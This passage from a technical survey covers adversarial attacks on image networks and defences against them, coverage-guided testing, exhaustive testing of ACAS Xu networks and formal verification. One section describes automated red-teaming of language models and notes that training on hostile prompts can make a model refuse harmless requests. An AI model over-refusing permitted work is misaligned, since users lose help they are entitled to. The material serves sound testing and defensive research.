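- A larger radius does not help the attack. Even if each input may move anywhere between 0 and 1, the attack ends at (0, 1), where y is still 0.1.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack misses.

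The other signs are one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and attacks that fail on some inputs even when they can change the input without limit. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticised researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, because some masked defences show none of the signs. Software can still make the checks routine. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens networks for masking before the main evaluation, partly by comparing white-box and black-box attacks.

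Weak evaluations continued after 2018. RobustBench lists four CIFAR-10 defences from 2019 or 2020 with ordinary accuracies of 89–94% but robust accuracies below 2%.

### Training on the worst cases

Adversarial training puts the min-max objective into practice:

1. For each training example, start at a random point within ε and run a few steps of PGD against the current network.
2. Calculate the loss on the resulting input, using the original label.
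3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.
4. Repeat with new attacks, because the worst inputs change whenever the weights do.

The last step distinguishes this from ordinary augmentation, whose added examples do not depend on the network's current weaknesses. In the example network, one training step on the counterexample (0.8, 0.6), with a learning rate of 0.05 and the loss −y, raises the output there from −0.1 to 0.16. The lowest output in the rectangle is now about 0.13, so the specification holds. Just outside the rectangle, at (0.8, 0.65), the output has risen from −0.2 to 0.06. If "not clear" was the correct answer at that point, the training has caused a regression fault.

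Training against a weak attack also gives little protection against stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large radius, the networks learned to classify those inputs correctly but had no robustness against PGD. Network size matters too, because a boundary that stays at least ε away from every example is more complicated than one that merely separates the examples. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate.

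Running an attack inside the training loop takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with ten PGD steps, a common choice, each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unperturbed images correctly after ordinary training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. Papers on robustness seldom report this comparison, so Bunzel (2026) reconstructed it for 186 robust models in *VanillaBench*. Where there was a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, at the usual perturbation radii. These comparisons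 are imperfect because the paired networks often differed in training recipe and sometimes in training data.

Part of the loss can come from the specification. Suppose two training inputs need different answers and lie less than 2ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε of both, so it would need both answers, and no network can be robust at both inputs. In ACAS Xu, the right advisory changes across many boundaries between states, so requiring constant advice around every state would be wrong near those boundaries. It would be better to use the same attacks to search for states where the network and the table disagree.

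Researchers still disagree about whether making networks robust must reduce their ordinary accuracy on images. Bunzel cites one theoretical analysis that describes the trade-off as inherent and other work that proposes reconciling the two goals through better definitions or training. Developers can adjust the balance with TRADES, a common training loss that adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack to the ordinary loss. This penalty is similar to the consistency penalty in AugMix but uses worst-case variants instead of random ones. Giving it more weight favours robustness. Developers can also combine a robust network with an ordinary one. One such pair on RobustBench reaches 95.19% ordinary accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

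Long training brings another problem, robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this in ResNet-18, a common network design, trained against ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, after 100 passes through the data, then declined as training continued. A developer can guard against this by measuring robust accuracy on separate validation images during training and keeping the version that scores highest. More data also helps. All ten leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench use millions of artificial images or build on networks trained with them.

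### Randomised smoothing

With adversarial training, the evidence of robustness is that known attacks fail. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. The developer runs the network on many copies of an input, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and takes the most common answer as the output. If the network gives that answer with a probability p above one half, the outcome of the vote stays the same for every input within a distance of

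R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which all the other answers lie beyond a flat boundary. If 10% of the noisy copies cross that boundary, the input must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from it, and has to move that whole distance before half of the copies cross.

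Distance here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by about 1.5/255 uses up a distance of 0.32. When every value changes, the certified radius in this example therefore allows much smaller changes than the usual limit of 8/255 per value. More noise can extend the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p.

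The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the network. It certifies that the answer is stable, but the developer still has to check that it is correct. The developer estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and each classification takes many runs. Other methods prove bounds for the network itself without sampling, and some use those bounds in training.

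### How robust the best networks are

The best results on the standard benchmarks are still well below ordinary accuracy:

| Dataset and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

For comparison, an ordinarily trained network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The 2018 entry for the method of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy. Progress has since slowed, or at least moved elsewhere. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

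The ImageNet figure comes from AutoAttack alone and may be too high. On CIFAR-10, tailored attacks lowered the score of a network built with the same method from 75.28% to 73.10%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which is outside the set that Bunzel examined, reports a higher ImageNet result of 71% for a model with about a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images.

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading CIFAR-10 network, asked how far more computing power could take this approach. They fitted the results of hundreds of training runs to formulas such as

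L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where L is the loss under attack, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Larger models and more data shrink the first two terms but leave E untouched. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The projection assumes the training methods of that time, so a more efficient method could change it.

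Part of the remaining gap comes from a fault in the test. AutoAttack fooled the leading network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. When three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified those images, 727 no longer fitted their labels. Some showed no recognisable object, and others clearly showed an object of a different class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The team estimates human accuracy at 90.46% on all the attacked images and 96.46% on the valid ones, assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network got right. These estimates are rough because the only human judges were the three team members. They still suggest that a perfect score at this radius is impossible and that most of the network's failures are real errors.

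Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why these failures persist. They started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a given class with more than 90% confidence, then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 20. A set of images that extends in nearly every direction fills so much of the space that any picture is only a small change away from it. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with fewer directions, as this explanation predicts, but even the most robust networks had far more directions than photographs do. The correlation does not establish that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust, although the team derived the link between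 dimension and distance in a simplified model.

### Does small-perturbation robustness help with natural changes?

Critics object that adversarial training solves a problem most systems do not have. Few failures in practice come from calculated pixel changes of 8/255. Snow on a traffic sign can turn a dark pixel white, a change of nearly 1 on the same scale, and a new camera may shift every colour in the picture.

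The evidence on natural changes is mixed. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* finds that adversarial fine-tuning helped a common type of image network generalise to structural changes, but not to changes in colour. A fair test also has to account for the drop in ordinary accuracy, and Ben Braiek and Khomh describe two measures for doing so. Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with what other models of the same ordinary accuracy typically achieve. Relative robustness compares it with the same model's accuracy on that data before the fix.

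Effective robustness and relative robustness can have opposite signs. Suppose a model scores 85% on ordinary images and 72% on snowy ones, and adversarial training changes these figures to 78% and 67%. If models with 78% ordinary accuracy typically get 65% on snowy images, the effective robustness is +2 points. The relative robustness is −5 points, so the new model would make more errors on snowy images than the old one.

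Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how robust ImageNet models behave on images far from the training data. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four leading models confidently choose different classes. Sixty people then chose between those two classes. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85–87% of the time, while each model predicted it only 49–51% of the time on the images designed to make that model disagree with another.

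The average had to be near 50%, because exactly one of the two models agreed with whatever a person chose. One of the four could still have come out clearly ahead, but none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust training had evidently not given these models the same category boundaries as people. Reznik and colleagues chose the images for being contentious, so the gap could be quite different for everyday pictures.

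Defenders of the research can reply that the min-max objective works with any set of changes. A developer who worries about rotation or lighting can search over angles and brightness levels instead of separate pixel values, then train on the worst combination. This answers the objection only for changes that the developer can specify. The developer must also repeat the work for each kind of change because, as Athalye and colleagues note, training against one measure of distance gives only limited protection under another. RobustBench lists other uses for networks that are robust to small perturbations, such as starting points for training on other tasks, and it scores networks separately on common corruptions such as blur and fog.

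The objection therefore applies to anyone who treats robust accuracy as a general measure of reliability. As a debugging method, adversarial training repairs failures in the set the developer specified. Even there, it can have side effects beyond accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, found that robust models are significantly underconfident, so a system that hands uncertain cases to a person would need a new confidence threshold after adversarial training.

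### Adversarial testing of language models

For language models, the search covers a set of possible prompts, because text has no direct equivalent of a small change to every pixel. In automated adversarial testing, a program or another model generates prompts, and a scoring model scores how close each answer comes to breaking a written specification. These scores guide the next round of prompts. Developers can then fine-tune the model on the failures, as described in the previous section, and search again with the new weights.

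This alternates between inner search and outer training in the same way, but each part is less precise. The scoring model can make mistakes, and nobody can define a radius within which every prompt should get the same answer. A search that finds no failures still gives only an upper bound on robustness. Just as adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy, training mostly on hostile prompts may make a model start to refuse harmless requests that resemble them, so developers need to include ordinary requests in both training and testing.

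*Scaling trends in language model robustness* (2025) compares several model families on classification tasks and finds that, without explicit safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust. They do learn more from each adversarial example, so a developer with few known failures can expect a larger model to improve more from training on them.

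## Testing every input, or as many as can be covered

Even if an adversarial search finds no failures, some may still exist. If a network can receive only a limited number of inputs, a developer can run it on all of them and check each output against the specification. If every output passes, this proves that the network meets the specification, because no input is left untested.

Few networks, as trained, have a small enough set of possible inputs to test every one. Computers usually store each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network in 32 bits, which allows up to 2^160 combinations. Jia and Rinard reduced this number by adding a rounding step in front of the network.

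### Rounding the inputs to a grid

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a finite set of values for each input. Jia and Rinard used the values for which the collision-avoidance table holds scores.
2. Round every measurement to the nearest of these values before it reaches the network, in operation as well as in testing.
3. Run the network on every combination of values (every grid state) and check the outputs.

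The deployed system computes f(q(x)), where q rounds the input to a grid state and f is the network, so the network receives only grid states. The grid has 32 distances, 41 angles to the intruder, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states. This count is for a single network, because the other two ACAS Xu inputs only determine which network runs.

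Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original training data, so they trained two networks on tables from HorizontalCAS, an open-source relative of ACAS Xu. The small network has five hidden layers of 50 nodes and chose the same advisory as the table in 96.87% of states. The large one has seven layers of 100 nodes and agreed in 98.54%. The comparison was with ReluVal, a verifier that calculates bounds on the outputs for whole ranges of inputs:

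| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Running all 860,672 states, for any number of specifications | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Running 60 states, for one specification | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| ReluVal, for the same specification | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while enumerating all states took just over twice as long. Enumeration also used only one processor core, while ReluVal used several.

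ReluVal's result, however, holds for the network as trained, on every input in a continuous range, while enumeration proves the specification only for the network with the rounding step attached. If a developer tested the grid and then deployed the network without rounding, the 860,672 passed tests would not prove that the deployed network meets the specification.

Rounding also makes the advice coarser. The grid angles are 9 degrees apart, so the network treats an intruder at 13 degrees as if it were at 9. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because it amounts to looking up the nearest table entry, and Julian and colleagues had found that this worked well in simulated encounters. Jia and Rinard did not run flight simulations with their rounded networks.

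### Which grid states a specification needs

Testing only the grid states that satisfy the specification's input condition can miss failures. Suppose the example network must output "clear" for every input within a perturbation radius of 0.38 around (0.6, 0.2), so x1 ranges from 0.22 to 0.98 and x2 from 0 to 0.58. On a grid with step 0.1, this box contains 42 states, with x1 from 0.3 to 0.9 and x2 from 0 to 0.5. All of them pass, and the lowest output is 0.1.

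Yet the input (0.6, 0.56) is inside the box, and its output is 0.04 − 0.16 + 0.1 = −0.02, or "not clear". Rounding the input at run time does not fix this failure, because it changes the input to (0.6, 0.6), which is outside the box and gives −0.1.

The test set must therefore include every state that a permitted input can round to. Here those are the 63 states with x1 from 0.2 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.6. Six of them fail, all with x2 = 0.6 and x1 from 0.5 to 1.

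Rounding can create failures too. At (0.46, 0.56), the unrounded network outputs 0.08, which means "clear". The rounded system evaluates (0.5, 0.6) instead, where the output is exactly zero, which means "not clear".

Jia and Rinard define the test set correctly, but their test of one specification seems to leave out part of it. The specification allows angles to the intruder from −0.4 to −0.14 radians. Grid angles are multiples of 0.157, so −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside the permitted range. The permitted inputs therefore round to three grid angles, combined with two possible speeds for the aircraft itself and at least three for the intruder. With three intruder speeds, there are 18 states for every distance. The reported total of 60 is not a multiple of 18, but two angles and five distances would give 60, so the test appears to have left out −0.471. The run over all 860,672 states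 includes that angle.

### Why rounding errors in the arithmetic do not matter

Computers store most numbers with a small error, called floating-point error, and the errors depend on the order of the calculation. At (0.5, 0.6), the exact output of the example network is zero. A program using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gets about −8 × 10^−17, or "not clear", if it adds x1 and x2 before subtracting 1. If it subtracts 1 from x1 before adding x2, it gets about 3 × 10^−17, or "clear".

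Many verifiers do not model this arithmetic exactly, because that would slow them down. As a result, they can prove a property that the running program violates, or report a counterexample that the program handles correctly. Jia and Rinard cite a report that Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, occasionally produced false counterexamples for this reason.

Enumeration avoids the problem because it runs the program itself. Any error that arises in operation also arises in the test, if the developer tests on the software and hardware used in flight or on an accurate simulation of them. Enumeration also works for any network design, because it runs the network without analysing its layers.

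### From single advisories to whole encounters

A network can satisfy a specification for every single advisory and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because each turn changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extended enumeration to this closed loop of network and aircraft. They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart:

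1. Divide all such collisions into cells according to the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading.
2. For each cell and advisory, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep the states in which the networks would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none are left, the collision cannot happen in the rounded system. If the search gets back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision.

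The assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, Bak and Tran had 1,267,200 cells to check. They usually found a collision path in less than a minute.

Rounding could have caused the collisions in the rounded system, so they replayed the starting positions on the original networks. These also produced near mid-air collisions. In one case, the aircraft had already cleared the path of a much faster intruder coming from behind. The system then directed it to turn right, back into that path, and about a minute later the two aircraft were 254 feet apart.

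Julian and colleagues had judged the same family of networks by the average collision rate in simulated encounters. That average can improve even when the system causes some collisions that would not have happened without it, and this happened here.

The rarer cases were also hard to find by random simulation. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each, under the same favourable assumptions. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, there were 17 near mid-air collisions per batch on average. When the altitude difference was shrinking, there were about seven in all 150 million encounters. In the same-altitude collisions found by simulation, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

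Some of the collision paths suggest that the fault may lie in how the designers encoded the angle to the intruder. In one encounter lasting 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as this angle passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

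They did prove the rounded system safe in a restricted case, with the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Using a finer grid, they found it safe in all 3.7 million cells, and the check took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. They checked for collisions once a second, and the proof does not extend to the unrounded networks. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found a collision in the original system at 964.

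### How fast the number of inputs grows

Every additional input multiplies the number of states. Adding three inputs with 41 values each would raise the time for Jia and Rinard's large network from 0.866 seconds to about 17 hours. Adding six instead of three would raise it to about 130 years.

Even small colour images have too many possible versions to test exhaustively. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256^3,072 possible pictures, or about 10^7,398. Testing only the variations of one photograph within the usual perturbation radius of 8/255 still leaves up to 17 choices for each value, or up to about 10^3,780 pictures.

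Some changes to an image can be tested exhaustively. In *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, Pei, Wang and colleagues describe VeriVis, a tool that can check every rotation of an image within a given range, such as five degrees. There are infinitely many angles, but pixel positions and colours are whole numbers, so many angles produce exactly the same image. An image with n pixels has at most n³ different rotations, so a CIFAR-10 image has at most about a billion. The result applies only to the image and the kind of change tested.

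In all other cases, developers have to choose a sample of inputs. Coverage criteria are meant to tell them how thorough the sample is.

### Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

Testers of ordinary software measure which lines of code their tests run. This measure is useless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input could run 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. Instead, they proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

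In the example network, with a threshold of zero, the input (0.6, 0.2) activates only the first hidden node, so coverage is 50%. The input (0.8, 0.5) activates both nodes and raises coverage to 100%. Both inputs lie in the box with radius 0.38 and give the output "clear", although the specification for that box is false.

Later criteria divide a network's behaviour more finely:

| Criterion | What the tests have to reach |
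|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Each of k sections of a neuron's output range in training |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs below or above that range |
| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above that range |
| Combination coverage | Each on/off pattern for groups of neurons in a layer |
| Surprise coverage | Different degrees of departure from the network's internal activity in training |

Even complete combination coverage would not be enough for the example network. The inputs (0.3, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2), (0.52, 0.55) and (0.8, 0.5) together produce all four on/off patterns of its two hidden nodes, and the network passes the test on each input. Within one pattern, the output varies linearly with the inputs, so it can be positive at the tested point and negative elsewhere.

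DeepXplore uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree, so nobody has to label the new inputs. Starting from an input x that all the networks place in class c, it follows the gradient to increase

Σ F_k(x) − λ1 · F_j(x) + λ2 · f_n(x)

Here F_j(x) is the probability that one randomly chosen network assigns to class c, and the sum adds the probabilities that the other networks assign to c. The first two terms push the chosen network away from the others' answer. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, and λ1 and λ2 set the balance between the terms. After each step, DeepXplore adjusts the change to keep the input realistic, for example by making all pixels darker by the same amount.

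Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, and found thousands of inputs on which the networks disagreed, averaging about one a second on a laptop. One self-driving network correctly steered left in a road scene but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. The generated inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3%. However, comparing networks cannot reveal an error that all of them make.

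### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, a new input that reaches unexplored behaviour becomes a starting point for further changes. For a neural network, the loop is:

1. Take an input from a queue and make several altered copies that should keep the same answer.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. If the answer is wrong, record a failure.
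4. If the answer is right but coverage has increased, add the copy to the queue.

Fuzzing does not need gradients, so it can change inputs in ways such as adding rain or replacing words. *RobOT* (2021) describes DeepHunter, a fuzzer that works with several coverage criteria.

*DeepTest* (2017) applied a similar search to self-driving networks, adding fog and rain to road scenes. No single steering angle is correct for a scene, so the method reports a failure only if the squared deviation from the human driver's angle exceeds a chosen multiple of the network's average squared error on the original images. Neuron coverage varied with the steering angle, which *DeepTest* took as evidence that coverage reflects how varied the tests are.

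### Testing combinations of factors

Combinatorial testing starts from conditions that people can name. Suppose a developer describes road scenes by weather, time of day, road type, traffic and camera position, with four options for each. Testing every combination takes 4^5 = 1,024 scenes. If most failures depend on only two factors, such as rain at night, the tests only need to include every pair of options at least once. There are 160 such pairs and each scene contains ten, so 16 well-chosen scenes can cover them all.

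The saving depends on that assumption. Any three factors have 64 combinations, and 16 scenes can include at most a quarter of them. A failure that occurs only when rain, night and heavy traffic combine would probably go unnoticed. The developer must also have thought of the relevant factors.

Input Domain Coverage obtains factors without anyone having to name them. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second network compresses each input to a short list of features. The criterion measures how many combinations of feature values the tests include, and it correlates strongly with the number of faults found.

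DeepCT applies combinatorial testing inside the network. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), it searches one layer at a time for inputs that activate combinations of neurons. A layer of 50 neurons has 4,900 on/off patterns across all pairs. A layer of 4,000 neurons has 32 million patterns for pairs and 85 billion for groups of three.

### Does higher coverage mean more failures found?

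DeepXplore searches for disagreement and coverage at the same time, so its results do not show how much coverage contributes. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures credited to high coverage more likely come from the adversarial part of such searches. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reviews experiments with natural inputs that found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network misclassified. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that models with high coverage were not necessarily robust.

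Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised coverage deliberately to see what else changed. They added a term to two standard attacks, one of them PGD, that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons of a layer. With different settings, they generated 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images for eight networks that read digits, classify photographs or steer cars. They then measured how coverage correlated with three desirable properties, with 64 results for each:

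| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that cause failures | 2 | 33 |
| Realism of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread over the predicted classes | 3 | 21 |

Higher coverage thus tended to come with fewer failures and less realistic images. The design may partly explain this, because an attack with a second objective has less freedom to cause errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they measured correlation. They do not call coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

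Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found coverage-driven methods less effective than gradient-based attacks, both at uncovering defects and at making networks more robust. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison and agreed, but they also found that adversarial training with gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered. This is the best argument for keeping coverage-driven methods, which are still useful if they find defects that gradient-based attacks and the adversarial training based on them miss.

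Other researchers responded to the criticism with better criteria. *NPC* (2022) measures coverage of the paths by which a network reaches its decisions. With test sets of 500 inputs, this measure correlated strongly with how evenly the predictions were spread across classes, one of the properties on which neuron coverage had done badly, but some of the correlations were negative with sets of 100.

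Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary and how they vary together. It needs no threshold and did better than earlier criteria in its designers' experiments. Kim and colleagues object that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set covers more output values.

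NLC's designers avoid such drops by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, they count and the final value is 62.5, but if they come last, they are ignored and the value stays at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to see how much remains to be covered.

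Kim and colleagues also object to the evidence for NLC. Its designers assumed that a more diverse test set should always score higher, and judged criteria by whether they ranked test sets that way. Kim and colleagues argue that coverage and diversity are different things, so a ranking by diversity cannot serve as the correct answer.

### Coverage for language models

Most of this research used image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on language models with up to seven billion parameters. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that made it wrong. If coverage reflected failures, adding the error-causing versions should raise it much more than adding the harmless ones.

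The coverage gains from harmless inputs and from failures differed by only 0.32% on average. In models of the type used for chatbots, for example, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless inputs and by 22.1 with the failures. Almost any new input increases coverage, whether or not the model gets it wrong. Some criteria leave little room for coverage to rise. At a low threshold, the original 5,000 inputs already activated every neuron in BERT, an older language model.

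The criteria were better at recognising variety. In 44 of 56 cases they correctly ranked test sets by how widely the inputs were spread, and in 30 of 33 by how evenly the inputs represented the classes. Kim and colleagues' objection applies here too, because these tests also treat a ranking by diversity as correct. The results still support Ren and colleagues' modest suggestion of using the criteria to choose a varied subset of examples when there is only enough money to label some of them.

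Coverage also gave some help with fuzzing. Starting from 1,000 sentences, the team generated 10,000 variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words:

| Guidance | Variants that caused a failure |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

This fits the negative results on images. Harel-Canada and colleagues added coverage to attacks that already followed the gradient towards failures, while here coverage guided a search that otherwise had no direction. Neuron coverage alone made almost no difference, but the combination found 29% more failures than random changes.

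The comparison holds the number of variants equal across methods, but not the time. At its observed rate, random mutation would need about 12,900 variants to find as many failures as the combination found in 10,000. Ren and colleagues report that guidance by all three criteria takes about 265 seconds for classification and more than two hours for translation and summarisation, where the models are larger and the outputs longer. A developer who can generate and check about 2,900 more variants in that time would find as many failures without coverage guidance.

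## Proving properties with logic and bounds

Coverage criteria measure how varied a set of tests is, but even a varied set leaves gaps between the tested inputs. Formal verification checks a property across a whole region of inputs at once, without the rounding step of exhaustive testing or the vote over noisy copies in randomised smoothing.

### Turning "for all" into a search

A specification of the form "for all x, P(x) implies R(f(x))" is false exactly when some input satisfies P and gives an output that violates R. A verifier searches for such a counterexample and proves the specification if it can show that none exists.

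Suppose the example network must output "clear" for every input within a perturbation radius of 0.2 around (0.6, 0.2). The verifier has to decide whether three conditions can hold together:

- x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8.
- x2 lies between 0 and 0.4.
- y is zero or less.

An attack such as PGD can only search for an input that meets all three conditions. A verifier must also be able to prove that none of the infinitely many possible inputs meets them.

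A CIFAR-10 classifier has nine wrong classes for every image, and an input is a counterexample if any of them scores at least as high as the right one. Developers can choose any region of inputs to check. For example, they can fix a few input values and let all the others vary. A proof that the answer never changes then shows that the fixed values decided it.

Meng and colleagues give the two standard requirements for a proof method: soundness, meaning that everything it proves is true, and completeness, meaning that it can prove everything that is true. Completeness assumes unlimited time, so even a complete verifier may not finish in practice.

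### Exact encodings

Once a verifier fixes which nodes in a ReLU network are on, the network is linear, and checking a property becomes a linear program that standard software solves quickly. Trying every combination would take up to 2^300 linear programs for one ACAS Xu network, so exact methods try to avoid solving most of them.

Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It uses separate variables for the sum entering a node and the output leaving it, and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent. In the example, y can be zero or less only if the second node's output exceeds the first's by at least 0.1. At (0.6, 0.2), Reluplex might set the outputs to 0.4 and 0.5, although the sum entering the second node is −0.2. It then tries to repair the mismatch, but changing the second output to zero makes y positive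 again, and raising the sum to 0.5 would move the input out of the region. If such repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into one case with the node on and another with it off. It often reaches an answer after splitting only some of the nodes.

Integer programming represents the switch by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Let z be the sum entering the second node and h its output. In this region z lies between −0.6 and 0.2, and four inequalities describe the node exactly:

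h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ 0.2a,  h ≤ z + 0.6(1 − a)

The inequalities force h to be zero and z to be at most zero when a = 0, and force h to equal z when a = 1. The verifier passes them, together with the three conditions above, to a general-purpose solver. The solver can also find the smallest perturbation radius at which a failure appears. For the example network, this radius is exactly 0.35, at which the output for the point (0.6, 0.55) reaches zero.

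Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in less than exponential time. This is because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle in which a, b and c are each true (1) or false (0). A solution must make every clause in a list true, such as "a or b or not c". The expression ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this clause is false and 0 otherwise. Subtracting all such expressions from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only when every clause is true. A second output can add up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x, where each term is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes the first output 1 and the second 0 therefore solves the puzzle.

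*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 puzzles of this kind with up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles have a solution. Four of the 13 competing tools solved all 100, so the worst case does not rule out good results on moderately sized problems.

### Bounds in place of exact answers

It is often enough to know that the output cannot fall below some value. Interval bounds are the cheapest way to find one. The verifier calculates the lowest and highest value each node can take and passes these ranges from layer to layer. In the example:

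1. The sum x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.8, so the first node's output does too.
2. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.6 and 0.2, so the second node's output lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The final output is therefore at least 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 and at most 0.8 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.9.

This range proves nothing because it includes both positive and negative values. Its lower bound combines the smallest output of the first node, which needs x1 = 0.4, with the largest output of the second, which needs x1 = 0.8, but x1 can't have both values at once. Such errors accumulate over many layers.

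Linear bounds keep track of how each value depends on the inputs. The first node is never off in this region, so its output is exactly x1 − x2. The second may be on or off, and the verifier replaces it with a straight line that is never below it. The line through the two ends of its range is 0.25(z + 0.6). Substituting it gives

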